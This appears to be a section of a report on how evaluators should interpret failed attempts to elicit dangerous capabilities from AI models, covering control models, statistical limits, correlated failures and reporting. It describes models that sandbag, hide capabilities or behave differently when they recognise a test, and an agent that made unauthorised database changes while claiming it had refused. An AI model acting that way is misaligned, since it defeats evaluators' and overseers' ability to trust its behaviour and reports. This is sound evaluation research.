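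*Three types of model organism*, a post about choosing test models, lists password-locked models among the worst-case tests. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* warns that such models may instead be "shallow", because memorising a few weak examples can unlock them. Both can be right, since nobody is likely to guess the password, but a little training often unlocks the model without it.

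The choice of controls can greatly change the result. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests. These are tendencies rather than skills, but the problem of finding them is similar. The researchers used two methods to instil the behaviours and two to stop the models from admitting to them. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, making ten guesses each time.

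The agent identified the behaviour in an average of 51 percent of investigations on the easiest combination of methods and 22 percent on the hardest. The best set of tools reached 87 percent on the easiest models, but on the hardest models no extra tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about 2 percentage points. An evaluator who tested that attack only on the easiest models would have greatly overestimated its power.

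Finke and colleagues therefore built a control model whose hidden capability was hard to elicit. It reported none of the harder security flaws under any of the prompting methods they tried, and at most 8 percent after three kinds of brief training. Yet in reasoning hidden from the attackers, it identified these flaws about as often as the original model did. It also reported more than 90 percent of the easier flaws, so an evaluator who checked it only on problems with known answers might have noticed nothing wrong. Training on unrelated material eventually elicited the capability, but took eight times as long as the researchers had planned for the attack.

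An attack can also miss a capability by damaging it. The original model hid nothing, but after the same three kinds of training, the share of harder flaws it reported fell from 71 percent to between 24 and 32 percent. An evaluator should therefore include some controls that show the capability openly, to measure how much of it survives the attack.

Some models can serve as controls even though nobody built them for that purpose. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used Chinese language models that their developers had trained to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often refuse questions about these subjects or give false answers, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they must have some of the knowledge. On 90 questions, several prompting and training methods got the models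 to give more true information, but none eliminated false answers.

Natural controls tend to make an attack look more powerful than it is. Researchers know that these models have the knowledge because it sometimes appears in their answers, so the test leaves out any knowledge that never does. The test can also make the attack look weaker than it is, because the list of true facts came from a different model and may include some that the censored models never learned.

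A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that the power measured on a control then overstates the attack's power against the target. Suppose an attack finds the capability in 90 percent of controls. If the target recognises half of all attacks as tests and never shows the capability in those, the attack's power against it is only 45 percent.

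*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that this problem has no complete solution for tests that only observe behaviour. A capable model could in principle behave exactly like one without the ability, so such tests cannot set an upper limit on what a model can do unless it cooperates. The first phase of the auditing game came close to this situation. Cedar had learned to imitate the small honest model, and the auditors concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. They were most suspicious of Yew, which was that small model with padding. The theory predicts that an evaluator who cannot draw fine enough distinctions will flag the honest weak model and miss the imitator, and that a control like Yew will reveal the mistake.

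The evaluator can at least measure how quickly an attack's power falls as the controls become harder. The table gives invented results for four groups of 20 models.

| Controls | Found | Lower limit on power |
|---|---|---|
| Show the skill openly | 20 of 20 | 86% |
| Locked after the main training | 18 of 20 | 72% |
| Locked from the start of training | 12 of 20 | 39% |
| Trained to resist prompting and further training | 3 of 20 | 4% |

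Across all 80 models, the attack succeeds 66 percent of the time, but that average depends on how many models of each kind the evaluator included. The separate rows are more useful because they show that a failed attack is fairly good evidence against a capability behind a simple lock but almost no evidence against one behind a resistant lock.

To choose the row that fits the target, an evaluator must judge how its developer trained it. Taylor and colleagues note that models deliberately trained to sandbag may be harder to detect than ones that come to underperform by accident. An evaluator who suspects the developer should therefore use the last row, while one with no reason for suspicion might use one of the middle rows. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing on many kinds of model because nobody knows which will resemble future ones. The controls should therefore differ in base model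 and in how they hide the capability, as well as in difficulty.

### Scores worse than guessing

If the target's answers showed that it was hiding something, the evaluator would not have to assume that the target resembled the controls. Neuropsychologists look for such a sign in patients who may be faking a memory problem by asking them questions with two possible answers. A patient who remembers nothing should get about half right. On 50 questions, someone who was guessing would get 15 or fewer right only about 3 times in 1,000, so a patient who scores that badly probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

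In *Below-Chance Blindness* (April 2026), Cacioli tried this test on three small language models. The models were told to underperform deliberately, then answered ten-option exam questions in four subjects. Guessing would score 10 percent. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below that, and the lowest score was 15.6 percent.

Two of the models, Qwen and Phi, mostly ignored the instruction to do badly and gave the same answer as before to between 61 and 89 percent of the questions. They were hiding very little, so they were poor positive controls. The third, Llama, did score lower, but by favouring letters in the middle of the list. It chose E or F for 58 percent of its answers, whatever the question. On physics questions where E was correct, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points after the instruction.

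Cacioli also told the models to pick the answer they thought least likely to be correct. Qwen and Phi then scored far below chance in most subjects, as low as 2.4 percent. They could avoid correct answers, but did not do so when told to underperform. Larger models might respond differently.

Below-chance scores are rare even among people who are faking, so clinicians combine several tests. A score well below chance would still be a strong reason to suspect hidden knowledge in a model, although Cacioli warns that quirks in how models choose among options might also cause such a score. A score at or above chance is much weaker evidence that nothing is hidden. A model like Cedar would pass the test easily, because it imitates a weaker model that usually does better than guessing.

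## How many failed attacks it takes

An evaluator learns from controls how often an attack finds a capability in models that have it. The evaluator must then decide how many times to attack the target and what to conclude if every attempt fails. The arithmetic is simple if the attempts are independent, but they often are not.

### The rule of three

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which this would happen only 5 percent of the time:

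(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit on p is close to 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in 1983. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells one of Hanley and Lippman-Hand's examples, in which a new contrast agent for medical scans caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The upper limit on its risk is about 3/167, or 1.8 percent. The old agent's known risk was 0.15 percent, so the new one could still be up to twelve times as dangerous.

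| Attempts, all failed | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. Statistical software may give a higher figure because a standard 95 percent interval leaves 2.5 percent at each end. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that, with no successes, the upper end of that interval is a 97.5 percent limit. For 520 failures, this limit is 0.71 percent instead of 0.57 percent.

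An attacker with 1,000 independent tries, each with a 0.57 percent chance of success, would have a 99.7 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95 percent confidence that an attacker with 1,000 tries has less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding at all, the evaluator would need about 58,000 failures and no successes, or 58 failures for every try the attacker has.

Even that assumes the attacker's attempts resemble the evaluator's. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) shows that random sampling can bound any model's average rate on a given kind of task. But it also proves that a limited number of tests cannot, in general, establish that a model never does something, because the model might do it only on a few inputs that nobody tried. If a model shows a skill only when the prompt contains a particular six-letter password, a million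 different random guesses have about a 0.3 percent chance of including it.

The upper limit also doesn't give the probability that the true rate is low. Calculating that probability requires a prior, a view of which rates were plausible before the test. Winkler and colleagues show that several priors meant to express ignorance give very different answers when there are no successes. Depending on the prior, ten failures can imply a 95 percent chance that the rate is below 24 percent, or a 95 percent chance that it is below a value close to zero. A developer who chooses the prior can therefore make the same ten failed attacks look like weak or strong evidence that the rate is low.

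They prefer a prior based on real information. For the contrast agent, someone might start by expecting the same risk as with the old agent and being 95 percent confident that the risk is below 0.75 percent. After the 167 patients, that person would be 95 percent confident that it is below 0.11 percent. Most of this confidence comes from experience with the old agent. An evaluator would need similar grounds for thinking that a new model resembles earlier ones.

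An upper limit can also mislead when someone uses it in a further calculation. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn girl who was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. When they used the rule of three's upper limit as the false-alarm rate, they calculated about a 2 percent chance that she had the disorder. Their best estimate of the rate put the chance at about 5 percent, so the limit that looked cautious had understated the danger. An evaluator could make the same mistake when an attack raises no false alarms on the negative controls and then raises an alarm on the target.

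### Testing against a threshold

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) uses the one-sided test described earlier, which presumes that the model succeeds at or above a threshold rate. The evaluator rejects this presumption if a model exactly at the threshold would have at most a 5 percent chance of producing as few successes as were observed. If every trial fails, this takes 299 trials for a threshold of 1 percent and 2,995 for a threshold of 0.1 percent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones were too weak to support negative findings at the thresholds implied by the evaluations' policy claims.

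A test that allows no successes will often fail a model that is well below the threshold. If the true success rate is 0.1 percent and the threshold is 1 percent, the chance of at least one success in 299 trials is 26 percent. Allowing one or two successes makes the test fairer but requires more trials. The table shows how often a model would pass. For a model below the threshold, statisticians call this probability the power of the test, which is different from the power of the attack.

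| Trials | Successes allowed | Pass rate if true rate is 1% | If 0.3% | If 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 41% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 59% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 5% | 71% | 97% |

The evaluator has to choose a row in advance. Someone who started with the top row and moved down each time the model failed that row's test would wrongly pass a model at the threshold about 9 percent of the time.

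A sequential test lets the evaluator check after every trial without this problem. The standard version, the sequential probability ratio test, compares two possible success rates, such as 1 percent and 0.1 percent. The likelihood ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 10 (0.01 divided by 0.001), and each failure multiplies it by about 0.991 (0.99 divided by 0.999). The evaluator passes the model if the ratio falls to 1/20 or below and fails it if the ratio rises to 20 or above.

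A model with no successes passes after 332 trials. If a model's true success rate is 0.1 percent, the test takes about 420 trials on average, and the model passes about 98 percent of the time. The fixed test with a similar pass rate needs 628 trials, so the saving is about a third. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40 percent when the capability is absent. An unlucky run can take much longer, because a model that succeeds three times needs 1,098 trials to pass.

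*Learning to be safe, in finite time* (2020) uses a version that stops only when it classifies a machine as unsafe. That suits continuous monitoring, but to claim that a capability is absent, an evaluator also needs a point at which to stop testing and pass the model.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, extend sequential tests to audits in which the auditor chooses each test case after seeing earlier results. Sometimes 20 cases were enough to reach a conclusion. Each audit tests two null hypotheses at once: that the model has no serious weakness, and that the auditor's strategy will eventually find one. Rejecting the second means the model has passed this audit. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass shows the model has no serious weakness anywhere only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any that existed.

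### Testing for several capabilities

A developer may test a model for ten capabilities, using 299 trials and a 1 percent threshold for each. If the model's true success rate is exactly 1 percent for all ten, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one wrongly passes.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests. The permitted error for each capability then falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, which requires 528 trials without a success. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) acknowledges that other corrections are more powerful but defends this one because it gives valid limits for every quantity at once and works with sequential tests.

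The developer can claim that all ten capabilities are below their thresholds without correcting for multiple tests, provided it drops the claim if any test fails. If one capability is at its threshold, it will pass its own test at most 5 percent of the time, so all ten will pass no more often than that. The correction matters when the developer reports the capabilities that passed and makes no claim about the rest.

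Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give a correction based on the Simes test. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) describes the Simes test as rejecting the joint null hypothesis if, for some k, the k-th smallest p-value is at most k times the permitted error divided by the number of tests. With two p-values of 4 and 4.5 percent, Simes rejects the joint hypothesis at 5 percent, while Bonferroni would need one below 2.5 percent. But rejecting the hypothesis that both capabilities are present shows only that at least one is below its threshold, so if both are dangerous, the model may still have a dangerous capability.

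Whether a strict statistical correction can hide real risks depends on the null hypothesis. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that it can in studies of whether AI helps people do harm. The null hypothesis in these studies is usually that AI gives no extra help, so a stricter test makes it harder to conclude that AI adds risk. It becomes harder to declare the model safe if the null hypothesis is instead that the capability is present.

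### How far repeated failures should change a belief

An upper limit on the success rate does not tell anyone how strongly to believe that a capability is absent. That also depends on how often the attack stays silent on models without the capability. After n independent failures, the likelihood ratio is

((1 − power) / (1 − false-alarm rate))ⁿ.

The evaluator estimates an attack's power on positive controls and its false-alarm rate on negative controls. If two attacks both have a 5 percent false-alarm rate, one with 9 percent power would need 55 independent failures to provide as much evidence as a single failure of one with 91 percent power.

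*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (July 2026), by Bandana Kaur of the research group at the security company APIsec, uses this formula to work out what sets of test prompts can establish. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 prompts. The table shows how well getting no harmful answers to all 520 would distinguish a given harm rate from half that rate, assuming the prompts are independent.

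| | Harm rate of 1 in 100 | Harm rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no harmful answers at this rate | 0.5% | 95% |
| Likelihood ratio, compared with half the rate | 1 in 14 | 0.97 |
| What a 50% belief in this rate becomes | 7% | 49% |
| Prompts needed for a ratio of 1 in 10 | 458 | 46,049 |
| Prompts needed for a ratio of 1 in 100 | 915 | 92,097 |

A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay would need the number of failed attempts in the last row. The 520 prompts provide good evidence against the common harm but almost none against the rare one.

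Using half the rate as the comparison affects the first column more than the second. If the comparison is instead a model that never gives a harmful answer, the ratio is 1/186 for a harm rate of 1 in 100 and still 0.95 for a rate of 1 in 10,000. The conclusion about rare harms therefore doesn't depend on the choice of comparison.

Kaur also argues that at a rate of 1 in 100, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. The likelihood ratios support this, but both results favour the lower rate, because even one harmful answer is fewer than the roughly five in 520 that a rate of 1 in 100 predicts.

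A skilled attack can provide much more evidence per trial than a fixed prompt. In Kaur's example, a red-team campaign, in which experts work on a model and adapt to its answers, finds the capability 90 percent of the time when it is present and raises a false alarm 10 percent of the time when it is absent. One failed campaign is therefore nine times as likely if the capability is absent as if it is present. It would take about 4,400 fixed prompts, none producing a harmful answer, to give equally strong evidence that the harm rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. It would take about 2,200 to give equally strong evidence that the rate is zero rather than 1 in 1,000.

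The campaign's rates are illustrative, and a high success rate alone would not be enough. If the campaign raised an alarm on 90 percent of models with the capability and 85 percent of models without it, five failures would give a ratio of about 1 in 8. Those five failures would be weaker evidence than a single failure at the original rates, which better distinguish models with the capability from models without it.

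### What counts as one trial

All these formulas depend on n, the number of independent trials, which evaluators can easily overstate. Prompt sets often contain many versions of the same few templates, and if a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. Dividing the total number of prompts by the design effect gives a rough effective sample size.

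For 520 prompts in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the effective number is about 274. With groups of about 25, the effective number is about 153, which raises the upper limit from 0.57 percent to roughly 2 percent. Kaur treats such figures as approximations and recommends a statistical model of the clustering for exact work. But if every prompt fails, the results don't vary, so the evaluator has to estimate the correlation from other data, such as results on positive controls.

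Repeated answers to the same prompt raise a similar problem. In its report on Claude 2, an earlier model, Anthropic said that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. Kaur points out that the published figures give a rate per prompt but not per response, although users receive individual responses. Treating the 1,640 responses as independent would also have been wrong, because responses to the same prompt tend to be alike.

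Repeated runs are still useful for learning how a model behaves on a particular task. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran AI agents repeatedly in simulated business software and checked the database afterwards for unauthorised changes. One task required the agent to stop until a review board had approved a change. Claude Opus 4.6 did damage in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single run would show no damage 84 percent of the time, and it would take 18 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing damage at least once. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for the damage rate is 5.3 to 32.8 percent, so the number of runs needed could be anywhere from 8 to about 55.

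Khurdi could treat these runs as independent because each started with a fresh copy of the database. But they all tested one agent on one task, so a hundred clean runs would not show that the agent is safe on other tasks.

As with attacks on a control, an adaptive campaign against the target counts as a single trial, however many prompts it includes. Counting a failed campaign of 100 prompts as one trial gives an upper limit of 95 percent on the success rate, whereas counting each prompt as a trial gives an upper limit of 3 percent. To get a second trial, the evaluator has to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first campaign.

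### When every run misses for the same reason

Suppose an attack has 90 percent power and a 5 percent false-alarm rate. If five runs are independent and all fail, the likelihood ratio for the capability being present rather than absent is (0.1/0.95)⁵, or about 1 in 77,000. This calculation doesn't hold if the runs share a weakness, which can happen even when they come from separate campaigns.

Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that something, such as a faulty scoring script, prevents every run from raising an alarm. The ratio becomes

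(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1⁵) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95⁵) = 0.126,

or about 1 in 8. Someone who started at even odds should put the chance that the capability is present at 11 percent, not 0.001 percent.

| Failed runs | Ratio if runs are independent | Ratio with a 10% chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 9.5 | 1 in 5.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 857 | 1 in 8.6 |
| 5 | 1 in 77,000 | 1 in 8.0 |
| 10 | 1 in 6 billion | 1 in 6.4 |
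| 50 | Negligible | 1 in 1.7 |

After three runs, further failures weaken the evidence. A working attack with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would probably raise a false alarm in 50 runs, so no alarms at all suggests that the attack is broken. If the attack never raised false alarms, the ratio would level off at 1 in 10. More runs of the same attack would not fix the problem in either case.

In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) found the same pattern in police line-ups. If there is a 1 percent chance that a line-up is biased against the suspect, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95 percent. They also studied software that checks whether a number is prime. Each round of the check catches a non-prime at least 75 percent of the time, so 64 rounds should make errors almost impossible. But they estimate that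 a computer without error-correcting memory has about a 1 in 4 trillion chance each month of a memory fault that makes the program accept every number. Extra rounds cannot bring the error rate below the limit set by such faults.

Khurdi's experiment produced a shared failure. In 12 of 16 runs, an agent based on Llama 3.3 70B made the unauthorised change while stating that it had refused. An evaluator who scored only the transcripts would have recorded all 12 as safe, and more runs would have added more such errors. More tests would similarly fail to correct the result if a model recognised every test and hid its ability.

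A 10 percent chance of a shared failure is not especially pessimistic, because even an attack that found the capability in 20 out of 20 positive controls may miss it in up to 14 percent of models that have it. Repeating the attack on the target cannot show whether the target is one of those models. Testing more controls can lower that upper limit, and running the attack on a positive control in the same session can catch a broken script.

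Using a different attack helps more than repeating the same one. Suppose two attacks each have a 10 percent chance of a problem that makes every run fail, and the two problems are unrelated. Three failed runs of each attack give a ratio of about 1 in 75, while six failed runs of one attack give only about 1 in 8.

Different attacks may fail for related reasons, though, especially when AI models carry them out. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the design effect, the correction for clustered prompts, to auditors. A group of n auditors whose errors have a correlation of ρ is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent auditors. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of auditors is equivalent to more than two independent ones. They cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent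 votes.

Models from different companies do not necessarily fail independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an older experiment in which 27 versions of a program, written separately to one specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An evaluator can look for such overlap by running both attacks on the same positive controls. If both attacks miss the same 2 of 20 controls and succeed on the rest, the second has found nothing that the first missed.

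## Reporting a negative result

Readers need the numbers from an evaluator's controls and repeated trials to weigh a failed attack, but few evaluators publish them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* reviews nine public documents in which AI developers describe their safety tests. Only one result in these documents came with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials, and none of the documents showed how independent the trials were.

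Academic papers have similar gaps. *Frontier Lag*, first posted in May 2026, identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Of the full texts covering models able to reason at length, only 21.2 percent stated whether reasoning was switched on. Of all the full texts, 18.4 percent gave the date of the test. Yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested.

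Leaving out test settings weakens a negative result more than a positive one, because the settings may have caused the failure. *Frontier Lag* gives a rough illustration in which nine features of a test each let a model show 90 percent of its ability. If the losses multiply, the test shows only 39 percent. Real losses overlap, so the figure is only a guide to how quickly small handicaps add up.

### What to include

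Kaur proposes a template with 22 entries for developers to complete for each model and each kind of harm. The shorter table below draws on it and also suits tests of unlearning.

| Field | What to give |
|---|---|
| Claim | The capability, information or trace, and the level below which it counts as absent |
| Access and budget | What the attacker could see and change, with the hours, computing power and tools |
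| Attacks and tuning | Each method, how the evaluator chose its settings, and on which models |
| Trials and successes | Exact counts, and whether a trial is a prompt, a task or a whole campaign |
| Positive controls | How many models with the capability the attack detected, and what kinds of model they were |
| Negative controls | How many models without the capability raised a false alarm |
| Smallest detectable effect | The weakest capability that the test would usually detect, and how often it would do so |
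| Upper limit | The highest success rate that fits the results, with the level of confidence |
| Assumptions | What has to be true for the controls to represent the target, and the test tasks to represent real use |
| Not tried | Known attacks that the evaluator left out, and why |

Clopper-Pearson limits require whole numbers of trials, so an evaluator should not calculate them from an "effective" sample size such as 273.7. Kaur recommends giving the exact limit for the raw counts and, if the prompts are related, a second limit from a statistical model of the clustering. Before the test, the evaluator should also choose the smallest effect worth detecting. Otherwise a developer could look at the results and then pick an effect that the test happened to be good at detecting.

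Evaluators can easily overlook the assumption that test prompts resemble real use. Kaur compared two common sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 queries from real users. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the users' queries. The users' queries were ordinary ones, so the comparison doesn't show how well the test prompts match those of real attackers. But a negative result on one kind of prompt doesn't limit how high the harm rate could be for another kind unless the evaluator can explain why the two should be similar.

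If a harm is probably too rare to detect in any feasible number of trials, Kaur wants the developer to admit that failed attacks cannot rule it out and to name the other evidence it is relying on.

When there is room for only a few sentences, the evaluator should state the claim with the attacker's access and budget, the exact counts, and the results on positive and negative controls. Readers can use these to calculate the upper limit and the likelihood ratio. If the report says only that "the model passed", they can't work out the number of trials or the power of the attack. Developers rarely publish the detection rate on positive controls, and it means little without the false-alarm rate.

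### Three common sentences, rewritten

"We found no evidence that the model can carry out a cyberattack" would be true even if nobody had looked. A more useful statement gives the effort spent and the procedure's error rates, as in this example with invented figures: "Two engineers with access to the weights each spent 40 hours trying to make the model carry out any of 12 planned attacks, and it completed none. The same procedure detected this ability in 18 of 20 models known to have it, and wrongly detected it in one of 20 models without it."

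"The attack performed at chance" leaves out how large the test was and whether the attack ever does better. Ten correct guesses out of 20 is exactly chance, but it is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 27 to 73 percent. An evaluator could write: "The attack correctly classified 104 of 200 records, half of which the model had unlearned and half of which it had never seen. Its true accuracy on such records is probably between 45 and 59 percent. On a model that went through the same unlearning procedure, but not for these records, it correctly classified 142 of 200." The last sentence shows that the attack can find a trace in a model that has been through unlearning, which a reader might otherwise doubt.

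No set of trials can establish that "the model cannot write working malware," because that claim covers every possible attack. The evidence might support a narrower statement: "With the prompts and tools listed here, and no further training, the model completed none of 299 tasks drawn at random from our collection. We are 95 percent confident that its success rate under these conditions is below 1 percent. We did not test fine-tuned versions." An evaluator who wants to claim more than a low success rate under these conditions has to test more kinds of attack.

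### A completed report

In this invented example, a developer wants to release the weights of a model called Tern. The developer filtered Tern's training data to keep the model from learning how to exploit memory flaws in software, and an outside evaluator has tested whether the filtering worked.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | An attacker with the access and budget below cannot get Tern to exploit 20 percent or more of unfamiliar memory flaws in programs written in C |
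| Access and budget | The weights but not the training data; two engineers for 40 hours each; 64 hours on one graphics processor |
| Attacks and tuning | Prompting with a debugger and other tools, then fine-tuning on 2,000 solved examples. The engineers chose the settings on six practice models and fixed them before receiving Tern |
| Trials and successes | One complete run of the procedure. Tern then exploited 1 of 50 flaws, each in a different program. Six or more would have been an alarm |
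| Positive controls | Alarms on 36 of 40 models: 20 of 20 with simple password locks and 16 of 20 trained to resist fine-tuning. Lower limit on power overall: 79% |
| Negative controls | Alarms on 2 of 40 models. Upper limit on the false-alarm rate: 15% |
| Smallest detectable effect | If the attack raised Tern's true success rate to 16%, the 50 flaws would produce an alarm 83% of the time |
| Upper limit | 9% of such flaws, for this procedure, with 95% confidence |
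| Assumptions | Tern is no harder to unlock than the controls and does not recognise the test; the 50 programs are typical |
| Not tried | Longer fine-tuning; pairing Tern with a stronger model; programs in other languages |

The 9 percent upper limit accounts for chance in the evaluator's choice of 50 flaws, but it would be just as low if the fine-tuning had been ineffective. The controls, which give the lower limit on power, show that the procedure usually works on models that have a capability to find.

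A reader can use the controls to calculate how much weight to give Tern's result. The raw rates give a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.95, or about 1 to 9.5. A cautious reader would use the limits instead. The attack may miss up to 21 percent of models with the capability, and it may find nothing in as few as 85 percent of those without it, so the ratio is 0.21/0.85, or about 1 to 4.

### From the result to a decision

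Whether to release Tern depends on the chance that it has the capability and on the cost of each possible mistake. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model is L times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one. Releasing has the lower expected cost when the odds that the capability is present are no more than 1 to L. The odds after the test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the rule is:

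release if prior odds × likelihood ratio ≤ 1/L.

A regulator who thought beforehand that there was a 10 percent chance that Tern had the capability would start with odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying by the cautious ratio of 0.25 gives odds of 0.028, or a 2.7 percent chance. If a dangerous release is 20 times as bad as a needless delay, the regulator should allow the release, because the odds are below the limit of 1 to 20, or 0.05. Counting the harm of a needless delay as 1, the expected harm is 0.027 × 20, or 0.54, from releasing and 0.97 from delaying.

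Other people could read the same report and reasonably decide differently:

| Chance before the test | Chance after the test | Dangerous release 20 times as bad | Dangerous release 100 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | Release | Release |
| 10% | 2.7% | Release | Delay |
| 30% | 10% | Delay | Delay |
| 50% | 20% | Delay | Delay |

A prior can reflect evidence from outside the test, not just temperament. Someone who has inspected the developer's filter and seen earlier filtered models fail similar tests might start at 1 percent. Someone who remembers that gpt-oss kept its biology capability after its developer cut back the relevant training data might start at 30 percent. The failed attack should lower the odds by the same factor for both, but their estimates still end up on opposite sides of the threshold for release. If stronger evidence lowered the odds by a factor of 100,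 both would release Tern under either view of the stakes.

Readers can also disagree about the ratio. Someone who suspects the developer of hiding the capability might look only at the 20 controls trained to resist fine-tuning. The attack missed 4 of these, so it could miss up to 40 percent of such models, which raises the cautious ratio to 0.47. If this reader started with a 10 percent chance that the model has the capability, the failed attack lowers it to 5.0 percent. That is just above the 4.8 percent allowed when a dangerous release is 20 times as bad as a needless delay, so this reader should delay. Readers may also disagree about how bad each outcome is, because the developer bears most of the losses from a delay while other people would suffer most of the harm from a dangerous release.

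An evaluator should publish the likelihood ratio and the counts behind it, and treat any final probability as one reader's conclusion. If a developer reports only "we consider the risk low", readers can't separate its evidence from its prior and its view of how harmful a mistake would be.

### Inability arguments

A negative result is usually one step in a safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe to release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and describes them as documents that engineers maintain from early development until a system is retired.

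An inability argument is the part of a safety case which holds that a model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out such an argument for cyberattacks:

1. The developer divides the overall risk into specific threats, each with an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a person without technical skills who uses the model to find flaws in critical national infrastructure.
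2. For each threat, the developer chooses test tasks that can stand in for the real activity. These might be "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The developer needs to know how well people of different skill levels do on them without the model.
3. The developer tests the model and argues that the testers drew out enough of its ability. For the most capable attackers, testers should ideally continue until no known method would predictably bring a large improvement.

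At each step the template lists "defeaters", or reasons the argument might fail. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly on, and a hostile state may have better training examples than the evaluators. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the danger threshold conservatively, so that a model would still be below it even if the testers somewhat underestimated its ability.

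The template treats each claim as true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that future versions attach probabilities instead. If an argument needs five independent claims and the developer is 95 percent sure of each, the chance that all five hold is only 77 percent. But the researchers chose not to set a numerical threshold for the overall risk, because linking test scores to one would imply more precision than the field has. The same caution applies to Tern, because the 9 percent limit concerns flaws in a test set and nobody can convert it directly into a probability of a real attack.

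The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) helped to develop the *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, which considers the argument good enough for systems with low capabilities but advises less confidence in it as test results approach the threshold. Near the threshold, small errors in the choice of tasks, the threshold itself or the testers' methods can change the conclusion.

Tern would still have passed if it had exploited 5 flaws instead of 1, but the result would have been much weaker evidence that it lacks the capability. Suppose that 3 of the 40 positive controls and 6 of the 40 negative controls scored 4 or 5. A score in that range is then only half as likely from a model with the capability as from one without it, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 in 2. For scores of 3 or less, with 1 positive control and 32 negative ones, it is 1 in 32. The regulator who started at 10 percent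 and was content to release Tern with a score of 1 should delay the release if the score was 5. A report that says only "no alarm" omits the score the regulator needs for that decision.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

The 2026 system cards, which developers publish when they release a model, show the uncertainty growing as models approach some thresholds. Anthropic's policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones.

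In its June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not reach the CB-2 threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, ruled out CB-2 again, with "some uncertainty". The company found it hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes the CB-1 threshold, so it treated Mythos 5.1 as having that capability and applied the matching safeguards. This puts the burden of proof on the claim that the capability is absent, as in a non-inferiority trial.

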